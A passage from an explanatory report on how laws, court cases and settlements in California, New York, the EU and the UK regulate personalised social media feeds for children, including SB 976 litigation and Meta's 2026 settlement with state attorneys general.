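A more serious objection is that popular videos may be unsuitable for children. Popularity depends partly on what adults watch, and a child can no longer keep fights out of her feed by always skipping them. Accounts that give the system little information show roughly what she might see. In the audit by Eltaher and colleagues, accounts registered as 13-year-olds that only scrolled still received harmful videos. On Douyin, before the government's crackdown, an account with no history received a slightly larger share of harmful videos than one with some likes and follows. Personalisation was still turned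 on for these accounts, but the results suggest that using less information about a child does not make her feed safe.

Turning personalisation off may mainly change who sees unsuitable videos. Suppose that diet videos make up 30% of the feed for 100 vulnerable girls and 1% for 900 others, an average of 3.9%. If a non-personalised feed shows everyone 4%, the total hardly changes, but the vulnerable girls see far fewer diet videos and the others see four times as many.

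That is probably a good exchange for diet videos, because the harm seems to come from seeing many of them, but it would be a bad one for footage of a killing, which can distress a child who sees it once. A non-personalised feed therefore needs an age filter at least as much as a personalised one does, and the filter works only if the platform knows the user is a child. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites a survey in which 63.8% of children under 13 used social media. Many of them presumably gave a false age on their accounts.

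## What do courts and legislators now require of children's feeds?

Companies can remove filters and buttons that they added voluntarily. Legislators, courts and regulators have begun to make some of these decisions for them, but some of the resulting rules affect ranking much more than others. California's law restricts the information that a feed can use, while Meta's settlement with the states mostly restricts how long teenagers can use the apps.

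### California's limit on what a feed can use

California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, usually called SB 976, in 2024. It bars companies from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. The Act defines such a feed by how it chooses posts, not by whether children get hooked on it. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains, a feed is addictive if it recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts for someone based even partly on information that person provided or that is linked to them or their device.

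The definition therefore covers a feed that predicts how long a child will watch, as well as one that predicts which videos she will be glad she watched, but not one that shows every child in California the same gripping clips.

The law's exceptions allow a platform to act on a user's clear requests. For the girl in the opening example, they would work roughly like this:

| What she does | Can it shape her feed without a parent's consent? |
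|---|---|
| Replays the lost-friend clip | No |
| Likes the clip | Probably not, since a like doesn't clearly request anything |
| Searches for videos about friendship | Yes, if the platform does not tie the search to her or her device |
| Asks for posts from a particular creator | Yes |
| Blocks a creator | Yes |

If a parent consents, a child can have a personalised feed, but for only an hour a day unless the parent changes the limit. Rijo notes that TikTok already sets a 60-minute default for under-18s. Platforms must also give parents a tool that makes a non-personalised feed the default. That feed can still take a child's age into account, so the law lets platforms filter out unsuitable videos.

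Until the end of 2026, the ban applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, companies must also follow the state attorney general's rules for assessing users' ages. This change could extend the ban to a 15-year-old who lied about her age to join and is recorded as an adult.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also passed in 2024, defines an addictive feed in almost the same words and also requires parental consent. It has no one-hour default, but it requires companies to use reasonable methods to determine users' ages and forbids them to offer a worse or more expensive service because a child can't have a personalised feed. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, which her office published in draft in September 2025.

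### The lawsuits over SB 976

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged SB 976 before most of it took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, largely upheld a lower court's refusal to block the rules on feeds (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson, 2025). But the courts blocked other parts of the law, including its limits on notifications and a default setting that hid like counts.

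The Ninth Circuit also held that a court must examine each company's feed separately to decide whether the law violates that company's rights. TikTok, Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, therefore filed their own lawsuits in November 2025. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules while those cases continue. He found that the companies were unlikely to win, but added that further evidence could still show that the rules are unconstitutional.

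Later that month he refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal. He said they had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026) reported that Meta then told the Ninth Circuit it would have to "fundamentally transform its services" unless it got prompt relief.

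California replied that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children" (quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court*, 2026). The state asserted harm more confidently than the research supports, since nearly all the experiments on ranking were done with adults. In early November, the appeal was still pending and California could enforce the feed rules. By then TikTok had also gone to court over a second, stricter California law.

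### An editor's choice or a mirror?

The First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects a newspaper editor's choice of what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to platforms that remove or demote posts they disapprove of. It left open whether that reasoning also covers feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". The California cases are partly about whether children's feeds are of this kind.

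The companies argue that a personalised feed is their own speech. TikTok says that by recommending videos, it tells users that the videos fit its values and that "we think you will find it informative and/or entertaining". Employees choose the system's goals, write the rules on what it may recommend and monitor the results. The companies also say that moderation and personalisation are too connected to separate.

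In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records in their marketing. Video platforms compare their use of viewing data to the drug companies' use of those records. They argue that they too can use information about their audience to make their message more effective.

The companies' other main argument is that children have a right to receive information. A child can still search, but she can't search for something she doesn't know exists. In its complaint, Meta (2025) points out that SB 976 itself calls these services "an important tool for communication and information sharing".

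Davila rejected these arguments. He compared the companies' claimed message to the sentence "we think you will find ____ interesting". People at the company decide what goes in the blank when it bans nudity, but a personalised feed fills the blank from the user's data. He wrote that a platform doesn't show someone cat videos because its executives think cats are good, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

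At a hearing in June, the state gave the grimmer example of a girl who passed out after her feed showed her a video of the "blackout challenge" (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*). It is hard to see that recommendation as a message anyone at the company wanted to send her.

Davila agreed that data can make an existing message more persuasive, as in *Sorrell*, but found no such message in these feeds. He also noted that SB 976 does not require platforms to remove any video or stop children from searching for one. Calvert (2026) disagrees in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calling the ruling a blow to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

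Meta's own account is much like the comparison with a mirror. It told the court that its feeds communicate to users that "their particular interests and preferences are reflected" on its services. But ranking also depends on the weights the company chooses. In the earlier value-model example, raising the weight on likes moved the football clip above the sad one, although neither the child nor the predictions about her had changed.

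This only partly helps the companies. People decide to give watch time a high weight, but that decision favours gripping videos on any subject and doesn't express an opinion about football or sadness. The companies' argument is stronger for rules about subject matter, such as YouTube's limits on repeated videos that idealise certain bodies. SB 976 exempts content moderation, and Davila found that the companies could separate moderation from personalisation because moderation largely happens first. The two are harder to separate when a platform applies a rule about subject matter after the ranking model has scored the videos.

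The Ninth Circuit described a spectrum, from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect "users' revealed preferences to them", so courts could reach different results for different apps. The Constitution can protect speech that is bad for a child and fail to protect a feed she loves, so a feed's legal status doesn't settle whether she benefits from what she sees.

### What the 2026 verdicts decided

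Juries have also considered whether companies should pay for past harm. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In August, New Mexico won a court order requiring Meta to pay $567 million.

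Payments of this size may persuade a company to change its ranking, but they alone do not require it to. The verdicts are also limited as evidence about ranking. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies were responsible for harm to one woman, whose experience involved the apps as a whole, and did not have to estimate how she would have felt if only the ranking model had been different.

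### What Meta agreed to change

A larger case, in which dozens of states accused Meta of designing features that addict children and of hiding the risks, ended in a settlement that requires specific changes. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Instagram head Adam Mosseri had started testifying when the case settled, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

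Meta and more than 50 attorneys general, including those of several US territories, announced the agreement on 26 August. The agreement is a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as an order. The table lists the main terms for users under 18, as described in Meta (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

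| Term | How it applies | Direct effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personalised feed | A teenager can choose it, or a parent can require it | Replaces personalised ranking |
| Content standards for ages 13 and up | On by default; Meta must maintain them | Limits which posts Meta can recommend |
| Autoplay | A teenager can turn it off, or a parent can require this | None |
| Like and reaction counts | Hidden by default | None |
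| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook, unless a parent lifts it | None |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts it | None |
| Notifications | Muted by default overnight and during school hours | None |
| Prompts | After every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day | None |
| Age checks | Meta must improve how it detects minors | Determines who gets the other protections |

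AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* explains that the alternative feed is chronological. The two-hour daily limit, the overnight block and the muting of notifications do not cut off direct messages, so a child can still talk to friends after reaching the limit.

Most of the terms last for ten years, but the daily limit and the overnight block initially last for five. If TikTok and YouTube accept similar rules, Meta must keep both restrictions for ten years and make them stricter. The overnight block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would fall to one hour per app. A teenager who uses only Instagram would have half as much time, but one who also uses Facebook could still spend two hours in total on the two apps.

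Some of the money also depends on what Meta's rivals do. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion over ten years, while California puts it at up to $17 billion. Meta says about $5.3 billion of its total is payable only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, an overnight block and age checks, and make matching payments. EPIC, a US privacy group, notes that roughly 30% of the money is not guaranteed.

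According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, the first guaranteed instalment was due by 26 September 2026, but a state gets no money until a court has entered that state's consent judgment.

The settlement and SB 976 now restrict different features. Courts stopped California from using SB 976 to limit notifications and hide like counts by default, but Meta agreed to do both in the settlement. Courts have so far let California require parental consent for a personalised feed, whereas the settlement gives teenagers that feed unless they or their parents choose otherwise. Meta has continued to oppose SB 976 since signing the settlement. On 10 September, it joined Google and TikTok in urging the appeals court to block enforcement, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported.

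### Does the settlement reach the engine?

The Center for Digital Democracy, a US consumer and privacy group, welcomed the new protections but said that they change Meta's features but not "the engine that drives them". Its statement, *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), identifies that engine as advertising. Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so it will still have a reason to hold that attention after it hides the like counts.

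The group calculates that $17 billion over ten years costs Meta about ten days' profit a year. If Meta pays only the guaranteed part, which it puts at about $12.7 billion, the cost is about seven and a half days' profit a year by the same calculation.

The criticism is largely right about ranking. None of the announced terms lowers the weight of watch time, limits how many similar videos can appear in a session or requires Meta to rank by what teenagers say they want. The personalised feed remains the default. The commitment on content standards affects which posts teenagers see, but it mostly preserves rules that Meta already had.

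A daily limit can still reduce the number of upsetting videos a child sees. Suppose diet videos fill 30% of a girl's feed, she watches for four hours a day and each video lasts 30 seconds. She sees 144 diet videos a day. A two-hour limit cuts that to 72, although they still fill 30% of the feed. She may benefit considerably if the harm comes from the total number of diet videos or from lost sleep, but much less if it comes from the share of her feed they fill.

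Some features may also change how long the ranking keeps her watching. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a less gripping feed led to shorter sessions that did the user more good. A prompt or a pause between videos could work similarly by giving her a chance to consider leaving. It is unknown whether Meta's prompts will have this effect, and the Irish pupils said they could dismiss the reminders they already had.

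The non-personalised feed replaces personalised ranking for anyone who uses it, and Meta must periodically remind teenagers that it exists. But people tend to keep default settings, and many teenagers like personalisation, so probably only a minority will choose it. Parents could make a bigger difference by requiring it, if they set up the supervision tools.

Meta calls the agreement a "new industry standard" that builds on Teen Accounts and gives parents more control. It argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so the rules will work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This is plausible, and it also suits Meta, which would otherwise lose some of its teenage users' time to competitors. The same reasoning supports a law that applies to all three companies, such as SB 976, which Meta objects to on free-speech grounds.

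The Center for Digital Democracy also objects that much of the settlement depends on Meta correctly identifying its young users, using systems that Meta builds and has a commercial interest in. The group wants outsiders to examine those systems. Under the settlement, an independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years, and California says the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources". Whether this answers the objection depends on how closely the auditor tests the age predictions.

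The agreement also creates an independent research foundation, and Meta will give it data from users who consent. This data could help show how what teenagers see relates to how they feel, but researchers would also need to vary the ranking randomly to learn whether it causes harm.

### Europe's duties on risk and choice

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems more directly. The largest platforms must offer at least one option without profiling for each system. They must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children's wellbeing. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

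A Dutch court ordered Meta to give users in the Netherlands a direct option for a feed without profiling and to keep that choice when they close the app or move around within it, according to Particle.news' *Dutch Court Orders Meta To Offer Simple, Persistent Opt-Out From Profiled Feeds*. The court held that automatically switching people back was an illegal "dark pattern", meaning a design that steers users away from what they want. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, and Meta said it would appeal. The order was not specifically about children, but it matters to a child who turns off profiling when calm and might not do so again when upset.

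In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines for platforms on protecting minors. It advises platforms to give children's explicit feedback priority over their behaviour when choosing what to show them, and to reduce the risk that a child is repeatedly shown one kind of content. It also advises that autoplay and other features that encourage excessive use be off by default. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform meets its legal duty to protect minors.

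The advice on signals comes closer to addressing the value model than anything Meta accepted in the US settlement. Under that advice, if the girl in the opening example pressed "Not interested", it would count for more than replaying a sad clip. But she never pressed anything, and most children who use social media mainly watch. A feed that relies on explicit signals would have little information about these children, and the platform would still have to decide what to show them.

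The Commission has also investigated TikTok and Meta over addictive design and rabbit holes. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. It said TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service, including the recommender system. TikTok rejected the finding, which doesn't settle whether it broke the law, because a company can still examine the evidence and respond at this stage.

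### The UK's two children's codes

The UK regulates children's feeds through two codes with different approaches. Ofcom's children's codes, which took effect in July 2025 under the Online Safety Act, deal with what appears in the feed. They tell services whose recommender systems carry a significant risk to keep pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. Services should also show some other harmful material less prominently, and larger ones should let children say that they don't want to see something.

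A platform can follow these measures and still rank everything else by predicted watch time. The rules would make a feed less likely to show a sad girl videos promoting self-harm, but they would not stop it from showing her ordinary videos about lost friendships all evening. They also depend on software recognising harmful posts, which Meta's body-image study showed can be very difficult. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its early fines under the act were for other failures, such as inadequate age checks on pornography sites.

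The older code, issued by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, covers the use of children's data. It requires online services to turn profiling off by default for children unless they can show a compelling reason to keep it on, taking account of the child's best interests. Services that profile children must protect them from harmful effects, such as being shown content that damages their wellbeing.

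This resembles SB 976's restriction on personal information but leaves more room for argument, because a video platform can say that its service hardly works without personalisation. In March 2025 the regulator opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the personal information of 13-to-17-year-olds to recommend content to them.
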